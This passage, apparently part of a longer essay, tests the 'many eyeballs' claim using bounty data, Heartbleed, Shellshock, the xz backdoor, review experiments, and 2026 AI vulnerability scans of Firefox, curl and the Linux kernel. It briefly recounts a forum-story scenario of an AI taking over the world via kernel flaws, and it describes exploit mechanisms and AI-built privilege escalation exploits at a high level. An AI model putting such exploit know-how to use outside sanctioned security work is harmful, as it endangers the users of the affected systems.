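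Returns diminish within a single programme. Discoveries peaked in the weeks after launch, then fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. If the decline continues at that rate, the total number of discoveries doubles each time t roughly triples. Individual researchers run out of bugs even faster. The chance that a researcher finds a kth bug in the same programme falls as k^(−1.85), while the total reward for k bugs grows only as k^1.40, so the expected payoff shrinks. Researchers who spread their effort over many programmes do better, and they tend to move on when a new one opens. Each new launch reduced reports to the existing programmes by about one or two that month.

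Maillart and colleagues, following Brady and colleagues, explain that each researcher has a particular set of skills and habits of thought, and finds little more in a piece of software after applying them to it. A programme therefore gains more from a steady supply of new people than from having many long-standing members.

Most researchers found only a few bugs in any one programme, and a small minority found dozens. The share who found more than a given number of bugs fell by about two-thirds with each doubling of that number.

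### Whether anyone was looking

Bug bounties give people a reason to look for flaws. Much open-source software has relied on volunteers, and some of the most widely used code has had almost nobody checking it.

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic for a large part of the web. Its Heartbleed vulnerability was in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent up to 64 kilobytes, and receive the difference from the server's memory, which could include passwords. A contributor submitted the code at the end of 2011, one member of the OpenSSL team reviewed it without noticing the problem, and it was released in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google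 and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and the OpenSSL team announced it on 7 April 2014, just over two years after the release. About half a million secure web servers were then vulnerable, some 17 percent of the total.

OpenSSL had more than 450,000 lines of code and one full-time developer, Stephen Henson, who earned around $20,000 a year from it. Donations came to about $2,000 a year. Raymond responded that in this case "there weren't any eyeballs". This is a fair defence, since the law applies only when there are enough reviewers. But it makes the law less useful for deciding whether to trust a program, because OpenSSL's enormous number of users had given the impression that plenty of people were checking it.

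The industry reacted by paying a few people to work on OpenSSL. On 24 April 2014 the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which thirteen companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and for security audits, and later supported other neglected projects. Anyone was already free to review OpenSSL's code, but the funding gave people time to do it.

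Shellshock, a flaw in Bash that became public in September 2014, had gone unnoticed for 25 years. Bash runs commands on most Linux machines, and one volunteer, Chet Ramey, maintained it. Bash could receive a function definition through an environment variable, a piece of text that one program passes to another. If somebody added commands after the definition, Bash ran those too. This did little harm in 1989, before the web existed. Later, web servers began to put text from visitors into environment variables, and a stranger could then take over a server by sending it a request that contained such commands. Stéphane Chazelas, a Unix specialist, discovered the flaw and reported it to Ramey.

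After the announcement, security researchers examined the same part of Bash and found five more vulnerabilities there within about a week. This is some of the best anecdotal evidence for Raymond's claim. The code had been open to all of them for years, but the announcement showed them where to look and gave them a reason to.

One of the extra contributors to xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, was an attacker. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful changes, while other accounts pressed the lone volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way to take over machines through their remote login service. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository,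 where reviewers normally read the source code.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later, before it reached the stable versions of the main Linux distributions. He was measuring the performance of another program, not reviewing xz, when he noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to its cause. Raymond's formal version of the law, which relies on testers, describes this better than the popular picture of volunteers reading code. The numbers claim also assumes that the people who join a project want it to be secure.

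The Linux kernel has many contributors, and its rules require developers to discuss changes on public mailing lists. *The Sound of Silence* (Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues, 2020) compared 30,396 changes from about seven months of 2019 with the messages on 200 lists and matched about 96 percent of them. The other 1,240 include some that the matching method missed and 64 that only undid earlier changes. But several maintainers confirmed that they had skipped public review, usually because they forgot to post the patch, and one had skipped it 40 times.

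Another 29 of the unmatched changes fixed 12 vulnerabilities. Developers had discussed these privately so that attackers wouldn't learn of a flaw before users could install the fix. This precaution is sensible, but it gives patches for vulnerabilities fewer reviewers than ordinary patches. Patches posted publicly may also go unread, since a message reaches one of the kernel's mailing lists about every 20 seconds.

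### How long vulnerabilities last

If having many reviewers made flaws easy to find, flaws in popular open-source code should not last long. Researchers measure a flaw's lifetime by tracing its fix back to the change that introduced it. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) did this for 11 open-source projects, and the researchers' university, TU Darmstadt, summarised the results. *Security bug lifetime* (Kees Cook, 2016) reported an earlier analysis of the Linux kernel by Jon Corbet. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu) covered kernel bugs of every kind, most of which are not vulnerabilities.

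| What the researchers measured | Average time before discovery or repair |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects (TU Darmstadt) | 4 years |
| Chromium, one of the 11 | about 2 years |
| OpenSSL, another of the 11 | about 7 years |
| Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 2010 analysis (Cook) | about 5 years |
| About 125,000 Linux kernel bugs of all kinds (Qu) | 2.1 years |

GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) also estimated that vulnerabilities in open-source packages go undetected for about four years, though it warns that its method probably overestimates the time.

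The median lifetime of a bug in Qu's data was 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*, so people found half of the bugs that they eventually found within about eight months. They found 86.5 percent within five years. A few extremely long-lived bugs make the average much higher than the median. The oldest, a networking flaw described in It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average*, lasted 20.7 years. Race conditions, bugs that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, survived more than twice as long as other types. The same large community was looking for all of these bugs, so its size can't explain the difference.

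*Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) suggests that faults in the kernel's audio code may have lasted so long because few people worked on it. The lifetimes of flaws in OpenSSL (seven years) and Chromium (two years) also fit the idea that neglected code keeps its flaws for longer. But Google pays many of Chromium's developers, and the two programs differ in age and purpose as well as in the number of people who check them.

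Vulnerability lifetimes are hard to compare over time. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, analysed 31,267 vulnerability reports on open-source packages from 2017 to January 2025 and found that the average lifetime rose by 85 percent, which they take as a possible sign of declining security. But a flaw enters the data only when somebody finds it, so getting better at finding very old flaws can also raise the average. The average can also rise as projects age, because only old code can contain old flaws. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* attributes part of a similar increase to this ageing. It also found that fuzzers had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities after they were introduced.

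A vulnerability may last because no reviewer had the chance to see all of it. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that it took at least four changes on average to create one, and that half then remained unfixed for more than a year. A reviewer who approves one of the changes that create a vulnerability may see code that is harmless until the next change is made.

Raymond also expected that with enough people the fix would be obvious to someone. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, measured how long projects took to deal with vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalogue. The median was 34 days overall, but 68 days in projects with more than a thousand authors and between 24 and 28 days in smaller ones. Projects with 5 to 50 core developers were the fastest, at 20 days. The relationship is weak, and some of the largest projects are operating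 systems that bundle other people's software, so their fixes take more work. Still, there is no sign here that larger groups fix vulnerabilities faster.

*Is open source security a myth* found no significant difference between open-source and closed-source software in how vulnerabilities come to light or how vendors patch them. One would expect a difference if public source code attracted a decisive number of extra reviewers.

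### What reviewers notice

Braz and colleagues ran an experiment to find out why developers miss vulnerabilities that need no special expertise to spot. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. Each participant received one of two versions of the code. The researchers did not mention security at this stage.

One version had an SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which the program pastes a user's text into a database command, so the user can add their own commands. The other accepted a number from the user without checking that it made sense, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative one. Both errors, like Heartbleed, came from using input without checking it properly.

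Of the 80 people who reviewed the code with the SQL injection, 52 found it (65 percent), compared with 14 of the 66 who reviewed the code with the unchecked number (21 percent). Participants who found the injection often said that it was a common problem and easy to notice. The unchecked number had no such familiar pattern, so reviewers had to imagine the attack themselves.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the unchecked number. Many of them said they had been looking for ordinary mistakes the first time. No comparison group took a second look without a warning, so some of the improvement might come from the extra time. But the code also contained an ordinary bug that 70 participants had missed at first, and nobody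 found it on the second look. This suggests that the warning changed what people were looking for.

Reviewers in real projects may be just as inattentive to security. Braz and colleagues cite a finding by di Biase and others that only about 1 percent of the comments in Chromium's code reviews concern possible security flaws. But paying attention isn't always enough, since 60 participants never found the vulnerability even when they knew it was somewhere in 140 lines. Of those 60, 45 were reviewing the code with the unchecked number.

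These results help settle an old objection to Linus's law. Robert Glass listed the law among the fallacies in his book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003). He cited research on code inspections, which indicated that reviewers beyond the first two to four or so find few additional bugs. That is about right for the SQL injection. If reviewers work independently, the first four add 65, 23, 8 and 3 percentage points to the chance that somebody finds it, and a fifth would not be worth the money. For the unchecked number, the first four add 21, 17, 13 and 10 points, and together they would still miss it 39 percent of the time. Glass's limit holds for flaws that most reviewers can see, but Raymond was more interested in the flaws that most reviewers miss.

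The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much attention matters. A 95 percent chance of finding the unchecked number would take 13 reviewers like those in the experiment, or 8 if each had received the one-sentence warning about security and looked twice.

### Why a head count misleads

Few of a project's contributors ever introduce or fix a vulnerability. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Developer Networks in Security Development* (Wang and Nagappan, 2019) examined the history of nine large open-source projects. Of the 19,362 people who had contributed to Linux, 14,046 had introduced or fixed an ordinary bug, but only 3,686 had introduced or fixed a vulnerability. In Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, 105 of 2,640 contributors had introduced or fixed one. The number who can find a vulnerability may be smaller, since these figures include people who only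 introduced one, or larger, since others may have the skill but never have used it.

Reviewers' seniority is not a good measure to use in place of their number. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, years of professional experience did not significantly predict who would find the vulnerability on the first attempt. Participants who reviewed code often did better, as did those who said they actively thought about vulnerabilities while programming. In Chromium, having reviewers who had previously helped fix vulnerabilities was also associated with safer files.

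Bounty hunters, Chazelas and the researchers who rushed to examine Bash all chose work that suited their skills. Raymond counted on this kind of self-selection. It is the part of his argument that has held up best, but it gives no assurance about code that nobody chooses to examine. OpenSSL and Bash each had millions of users, but for years hardly anyone able to find their worst flaws was looking for them.

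## What capable AI reviewers have found in heavily reviewed software

Firefox, curl and the Linux kernel have had far more scrutiny than OpenSSL or Bash had before 2014. Paid security teams, bounty hunters and fuzzers have searched all three for years, so any flaw still in them has probably got past many reviewers. If a more capable reviewer then finds many serious flaws, greater skill has found what many reviewers missed. Several AI models provided a test of this in 2026.

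### How an AI reviewer examines code

An AI reviewer is a language model connected to a harness, a program that gives the model files to read, tools to run and instructions about where to look. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the harness that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, built for its own code. The harness starts many temporary virtual machines and assigns each one a target file. The instruction to the model is essentially that there is a bug in this part of the code, and that the model should find it and build a test case.

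The model reads the file and follows its connections to the rest of the program, looking for something that the code assumes but does not enforce. One flaw found this way, which fuzzers had missed for years, was in Firefox's handling of tables. A web page can make a table cell span several rows, and Firefox limits how many. But the value zero, which means "all the remaining rows", bypassed the limit. A table with more than 65,535 rows then overflowed a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number larger than that.

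Reading the code can suggest such a flaw but doesn't prove that it is real, because another part of the program may prevent it. The model therefore writes a small test, such as a web page with a very long table, and runs it. Mozilla relies on a tool called AddressSanitizer to detect incorrect memory use. If the tool detects no error, the model revises or drops its guess. If it detects one, the model writes a report that explains the cause and attaches the test. Mozilla's system then compares the report with known bugs, and engineers judge how serious the flaw is and fix it.

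Anthropic researchers Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that their model Claude works best when it can check its own work with another tool. They call this kind of check a "task verifier" and used two on the patches Claude proposed. One tried to trigger the original bug again, and the other ran the program's existing tests to see whether the patch had broken anything else.

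Mozilla had tried earlier models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, without this step. Those models judged code by reading it and raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. A model that has to produce a crash can discard most of its bad guesses before anyone sees them, but this works best for flaws with an unmistakable symptom. The holiday program in the experiment by Braz and colleagues did not crash when it accepted a negative number, and a tool can't flag that unless somebody has specified what the program should do.

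Language models can also help weaker reviewers, such as fuzzers, reach more code. *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (Bar, 2026) describes how Google used language models to write fuzzing targets, the small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs into a particular part of a project. This extended fuzzing to more than 370,000 additional lines in 272 open-source projects and exposed 26 unknown vulnerabilities, one of which had probably been in OpenSSL for about two decades. The fuzzers themselves had not improved, but they could now find bugs in code they had never reached before.

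### Firefox

Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 look for vulnerabilities in Firefox because the browser is complex and unusually well tested. Ben Asher and colleagues first asked the model to find old vulnerabilities in old versions. It found a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data. They then asked for new flaws in the current version. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. The flaw was in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. By the time the researchers had checked and reported it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

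Over two weeks, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. The researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports in all. Mozilla had encouraged them to send crashes in bulk, even when unsure whether they mattered for security, so the other 90 reports were not all mistakes.

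A later scan used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One was fifteen years old and another was twenty.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Besides the 271, Mozilla's staff found 111, roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla therefore found about 345 of the 423 with language models and about 37 with fuzzing and similar methods.

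The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out that the official advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries. Mozilla had grouped most of the bugs found by its own staff into three entries, which together covered 316 bugs.

Mozilla rates flaws "high" when ordinary browsing could trigger them, and it usually judges by the type of crash, without checking whether an attack would work. Even an exploitable flaw usually has to be combined with others, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few permissions. Some of the 271 flaws were ways out of the sandbox, which are useful only to an attacker who has already taken over the process inside it. Still, Mozilla remarks that a single bug of this kind would have been a red alert in 2025.

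The increase from 22 vulnerabilities to 271 can't be attributed to the second model alone. Mozilla also credits improved harnesses. It built its own harness after Anthropic's first reports, and with Opus 4.6 that harness was already finding many previously unknown flaws. The two scans also differed in how much computing they used and who ran them.

Mozilla says it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Its engineers have years of experience with the work of such researchers, so their judgement deserves some weight. But they made it after reading a finished explanation, and following an explanation is much easier than finding the flaw. They also saw only the flaws that the model found and demonstrated, so any that were too hard for both people and the model would not have appeared.

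If Mozilla is right, the 271 flaws survived because there were too few elite researchers to examine every file. A researcher who spent enough time on the right file would have had a reasonable chance of finding each flaw. Mythos Preview let Mozilla put a highly skilled reviewer on one file after another. The result therefore partly supports both claims. Reviewers needed skill that the fuzzers lacked to find these flaws, and it helped to have many such reviewers.

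The harness's logs show that the models tried many times to escape the browser's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, and failed every time. In earlier years, several researchers had escaped this way by altering the prototypes used by the privileged part of the browser. Mozilla had since frozen these prototypes so that nothing could alter them, instead of fixing each case separately.

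AI reviewers have had similar results in closed-source software, on a smaller scale. Bar reports that Microsoft used a system of more than 100 specialised AI agents to examine the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins. The system helped researchers find 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities, four of them critical.

### A competition with planted flaws

Nobody can say what share of Firefox's flaws Mythos Preview found, because the total is unknown. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in real open-source programs. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams had to find and patch the flaws without human help. Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzers and other established tools.

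Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

Unlike the Firefox figures, these include a count of what the systems missed. They show quick progress, but they combine all the teams' results, so a typical single system found fewer flaws. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the organisers had to write flaws that a test could demonstrate, while the natural flaws left in a well-tested program are those that earlier tests missed. Some planted flaws escaped all seven systems, although the organisers considered none of them impossible to find. The models of 2026 are far stronger than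 those available to the finalists, so the share of planted flaws found would presumably be higher today.

### curl

curl is a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. In May 2026 somebody with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's code, about 178,000 lines, and sent the project a report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were behaviours that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms among them.

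curl's lead developer concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing. The scan does show that a very capable model can find little in a program when people have looked after it well. But Mythos Preview was not the first AI reviewer to examine curl. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between two and three hundred fixes, including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities, and had presumably removed many of the easier flaws. It was also a single scan. In OpenBSD, the same model needed about a thousand runs to find the 27-year-old flaw.

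Reviewers went on to find many more vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project had confirmed 81 in 2026 by November, compared with 188 published in its history up to May. AISLE found 35 with its AI tools over a year or so, more than any other group or person has found.

Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, reported the most serious flaw in September after finding it with the company's OSS Scanner, which examines important open-source projects. It was another use-after-free, in the code that uploads data over HTTP/2, a widely used web protocol. In rare conditions, a hostile server could have run its own code on the machine that was sending it a file. Stenberg calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time. The Mythos scan reported in May had covered HTTP/2 and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities anywhere in curl, so it missed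 this flaw if the flaw was already there.

On 5 November the OSS Scanner sent curl 45 more vulnerability reports. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so they might have accepted a few more earlier in the year. In total, 41 of the 45 reports identified real bugs, but the scanner was much less reliable at distinguishing vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs.

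Stenberg also notes that the bugs AI finds tend to be ones no user has run into. This fits the account by Brady and colleagues, in which the bugs that cause frequent failures are removed first. Many of the remaining bugs make no practical difference, but a hostile server could have set off the HTTP/2 flaw on purpose.

### The Linux kernel

Some years before these results, a writer on an internet forum used Linux to argue that AI would find little of importance. The writer was criticising a story in which an AI takes over the world, partly by exploiting unknown flaws in the kernel. The writer argued that a large share of the world's human and computing effort already goes into finding bugs in Linux. Specialised teams and programs would therefore have found and used any serious flaws within reach, so the remaining ones must be minor and hard to exploit. This is a strong form of the numbers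 claim, because it treats the amount of past effort as evidence that little is left to find.

One reader replied that companies do find such flaws but sell them to governments instead of reporting them. This is a good objection because a flaw can remain unfixed even when people know about it. The argument also depends on all this effort covering the whole kernel, about 40 million lines, with enough skill.

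The number of known vulnerabilities has since risen steeply. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's main maintainers. Releases from version 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 CVEs each. The number rose to around 1,000 from version 7.0 and passed 1,500 in 7.2. AI tools caught most of the bugs in the recent releases.

These numbers fit the forum writer's view better than they seem to. The kernel's maintainers give a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security, and TechSpot says that the vast majority are low-priority or concern obsolete drivers and features. Earlier in the year the maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an outdated telephone technology, which had contained dozens of CVEs. The counts also don't separate the effect of better models from the effect of many more people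 using them, since both changes happened in the same period. As Bar argues, a rising count can also mean that detection has improved and the software is no worse than before.

OpenAI's results are much harder to reconcile with the forum argument. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated system that searches for flaws, confirms them, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them and writes patches. In a $1.2 million run on the Linux kernel, the system confirmed 948 local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and says the agents built a working exploit for each.

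*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already discussing about a third of the flaws in public, which leaves more than 600 that they were not. An attacker needs some access to the machine to use any of them, so they are less dangerous than flaws that work over the internet. But there are hundreds of them, each with a working exploit that can take over a computer, so they are not minor in the forum writer's sense.

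OpenAI also compared two models, which provides the best evidence so far about skill. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 5.7 times as many as the 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with the same harness. Part of the difference may come from exploiting flaws rather than finding them. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built exploits for just over half of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have found many flaws that it could not exploit.

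### Cryptography

The cryptographic algorithms that protect the internet have had more demanding review than almost any software. Their designers publish them, and mathematicians around the world try to break them, sometimes for decades. People trust an algorithm mainly because these attempts have failed.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government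 had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. According to the Financial Times, the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

Unlike the flaws in Firefox or curl, a mathematical weakness lies in the algorithm itself, so even a perfect implementation has it. A shortage of expert reviewers explained the flaws in OpenSSL's code, but it cannot explain why these weaknesses were missed unless the algorithms turn out to be obscure. This may be the year's most important result for the intelligence claim, because a model found something that many skilled people had missed when they studied a short, public and precisely defined object. How impressive it is will depend on which algorithms are affected, because experts have studied some far more closely than others. It is also too early to say whether Mozilla's remark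 about elite humans holds here, or whether the models found something that people would not have found on their own for a long time.

### Whether the flaws are running out

Mozilla draws a much larger conclusion from its results, that the "defects are finite" and defenders can now find them all. It argues that attackers have long had the advantage because they can spend months of expert work finding one bug that automatic tools miss, and that this advantage disappears if a model can find everything an expert can. Mozilla also doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds of flaw that nobody can understand today. Firefox is complex, but people designed it in modules so that they could reason about whether it works correctly, and this limits how complicated its bugs can be.

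A program that does not change has a finite number of bugs, but finding many in one scan does not show how many are left. A better test is to scan the same software again with other models. If the first scans found most of the flaws, later scans should find few new ones.

| Software and date of report | Model or tool | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity |
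| Firefox, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 vulnerabilities, 180 of them high severity |
| Firefox, November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 vulnerabilities, all high severity |
| curl, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 low-severity vulnerability |
| curl, September 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 high-severity vulnerability |
| curl, November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 5 low-severity vulnerabilities |
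| Linux kernel, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 vulnerabilities with working exploits |
| Linux kernel, November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 948 vulnerabilities with working exploits |

OpenAI announced the latest Firefox result in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. The model found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). InternetUA adds that the model showed another 30 known flaws to be more serious than previously believed. Mozilla had kept searching with AI models during the roughly six months between the Mythos scan and this result.

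Chauvin's guess that Mythos Preview and earlier tools had found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they reviewed now looks too high for Firefox. Scans by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview together found 194 high-severity flaws. If that was 70 to 80 percent of the total, about 50 to 80 were left, and GPT-6 Cyber alone has found 81. This check is rough because Mozilla's high-severity category may be broader than what Chauvin meant, other reviewers found flaws too, and some of the 81 may be in code that developers have added since April.

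The number of vulnerabilities listed for each Firefox release is a poor guide to the trend. Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reports 76 for a release in late September. A month later, Firefox 159 had 167, of which 108 were high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). But *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now lists the memory-safety bugs its own staff find individually instead of in groups. Under the old method, Firefox 150 in April had 41 entries for well over 300 bugs, so the 167 entries in October could represent either more bugs or far fewer. They do show that Mozilla was still fixing many serious flaws.

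So up to December 2026, the flaws in Firefox and Linux showed no sign of running out. Repeating the same scan does bring fewer new findings each time, as happened with the ten scans of Pillow. The comparison of two models on Linux suggests that this happens because a reviewer reaches the limit of its ability, possibly long before the code runs out of flaws. A stronger model then finds more flaws. Brady and colleagues describe a spread of difficulty that would produce the same pattern, with about as many flaws in each harder band as in the one before.

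curl is the most encouraging case for Mozilla's view. Its code is far smaller than that of Firefox or Linux, several AI tools have searched it repeatedly, and the 45 reports in November contained nothing worse than low severity. The flaw found in September is a reason for caution, since it came after more than a year of such searches. Stenberg wrote in the autumn that he did not expect the flood of reports to subside within the next several months.

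These comparisons don't properly test whether flaws are running out, because developers kept adding code between scans. curl's developers merged more than 300 changes in a little over three weeks in the autumn of 2026, including about 200 bug fixes, and any of these could have introduced a new flaw. For a proper test, researchers would need to start with one version of a program, change it only to fix the flaws each model found, and give each new model the same budget.

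To "find them all" in a program that keeps changing, reviewers have to remove flaws faster than developers add them. Mozilla plans to have AI models examine each change as it arrives, which would catch some new flaws before release and leave the models to work through a stock of old ones that no longer grows. But Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI may write more and more of the code, and that programs could then become too complicated for people to understand. In that case, bugs might become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them.

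## Whether AI reviewers miss the same things

An AI search usually runs many copies of one model, as Mozilla's did. Raymond's argument relied on reviewers who differ from one another, but copies of a model share all their training. They differ only in the files and instructions they receive and in the random choices the model makes as it writes. If its training left the model unable to recognise some kind of flaw, every copy will miss it.

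### A limit that more copies cannot lower

When reviewers' misses are independent, n of them all miss a flaw with probability (1 − p)^n. Now suppose that a share c of the flaws are shared blind spots, which none of these reviewers can see. The chance that all n miss a flaw picked at random becomes

c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1 and c = 0.2, 29 reviewers miss 24 percent of the flaws, compared with 5 percent without shared blind spots. Adding more reviewers never brings the figure below 20 percent.

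Using two families of models as reviewers would help if they missed flaws independently. In that case, if each family missed 20% of the flaws, together they would miss only 4%.

| Number of reviewers | No shared blind spots | One family, blind to 20% of flaws | Two equal-sized families, each blind to an unrelated 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% missed | 48% missed | 45% missed |
| 29 | 5% | 24% | 14% |
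| 100 | under 0.01% | 20% | 4% |

Adding a second model family helps a small group of reviewers only a little but a large group a lot. If both families miss the same flaws, though, adding the second helps no more than adding copies of the first.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several people or teams each write a version of a program from the same requirements. A computer runs all the versions and uses the output most of them agree on. The hope was that the versions would fail independently. If two versions each fail once in ten thousand runs, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run only once in a hundred million.

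Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

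Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Their individual failure rates imply about 127 such tests if failures are independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and one of the California programs failed all of those too, though it failed fewer than one test in a thousand overall.

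About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, rather than blaming the requirements, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They also suggested that compilers and testing may catch the mistakes peculiar to one person and leave the ones that many people make. If so, an unusually large share of the faults left in heavily reviewed software should be ones that many people miss.

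Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were small classroom exercises, written without a strict development method and poorly tested. They pointed to their own study, in which teams wrote a program in six languages and only one pair among 82 early faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote goes wrong when versions fail on the same input, even if their faults are different. In their own data, faults in unrelated parts of the programs had often caused failures on the same input. They could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence.

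This account comes from one side of the dispute. But a NASA study of 20 programs also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently, and its result is harder to dismiss because the group that did the analysis included one of Avizienis's former students.

Redundancy still helped. The average version failed on 0.07 percent of tests, and a majority vote among three versions failed on 0.004 percent, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

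*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made each version cheap to produce. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more faults than versions written by students 3,000 miles apart.

### The mistakes of different language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used records of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

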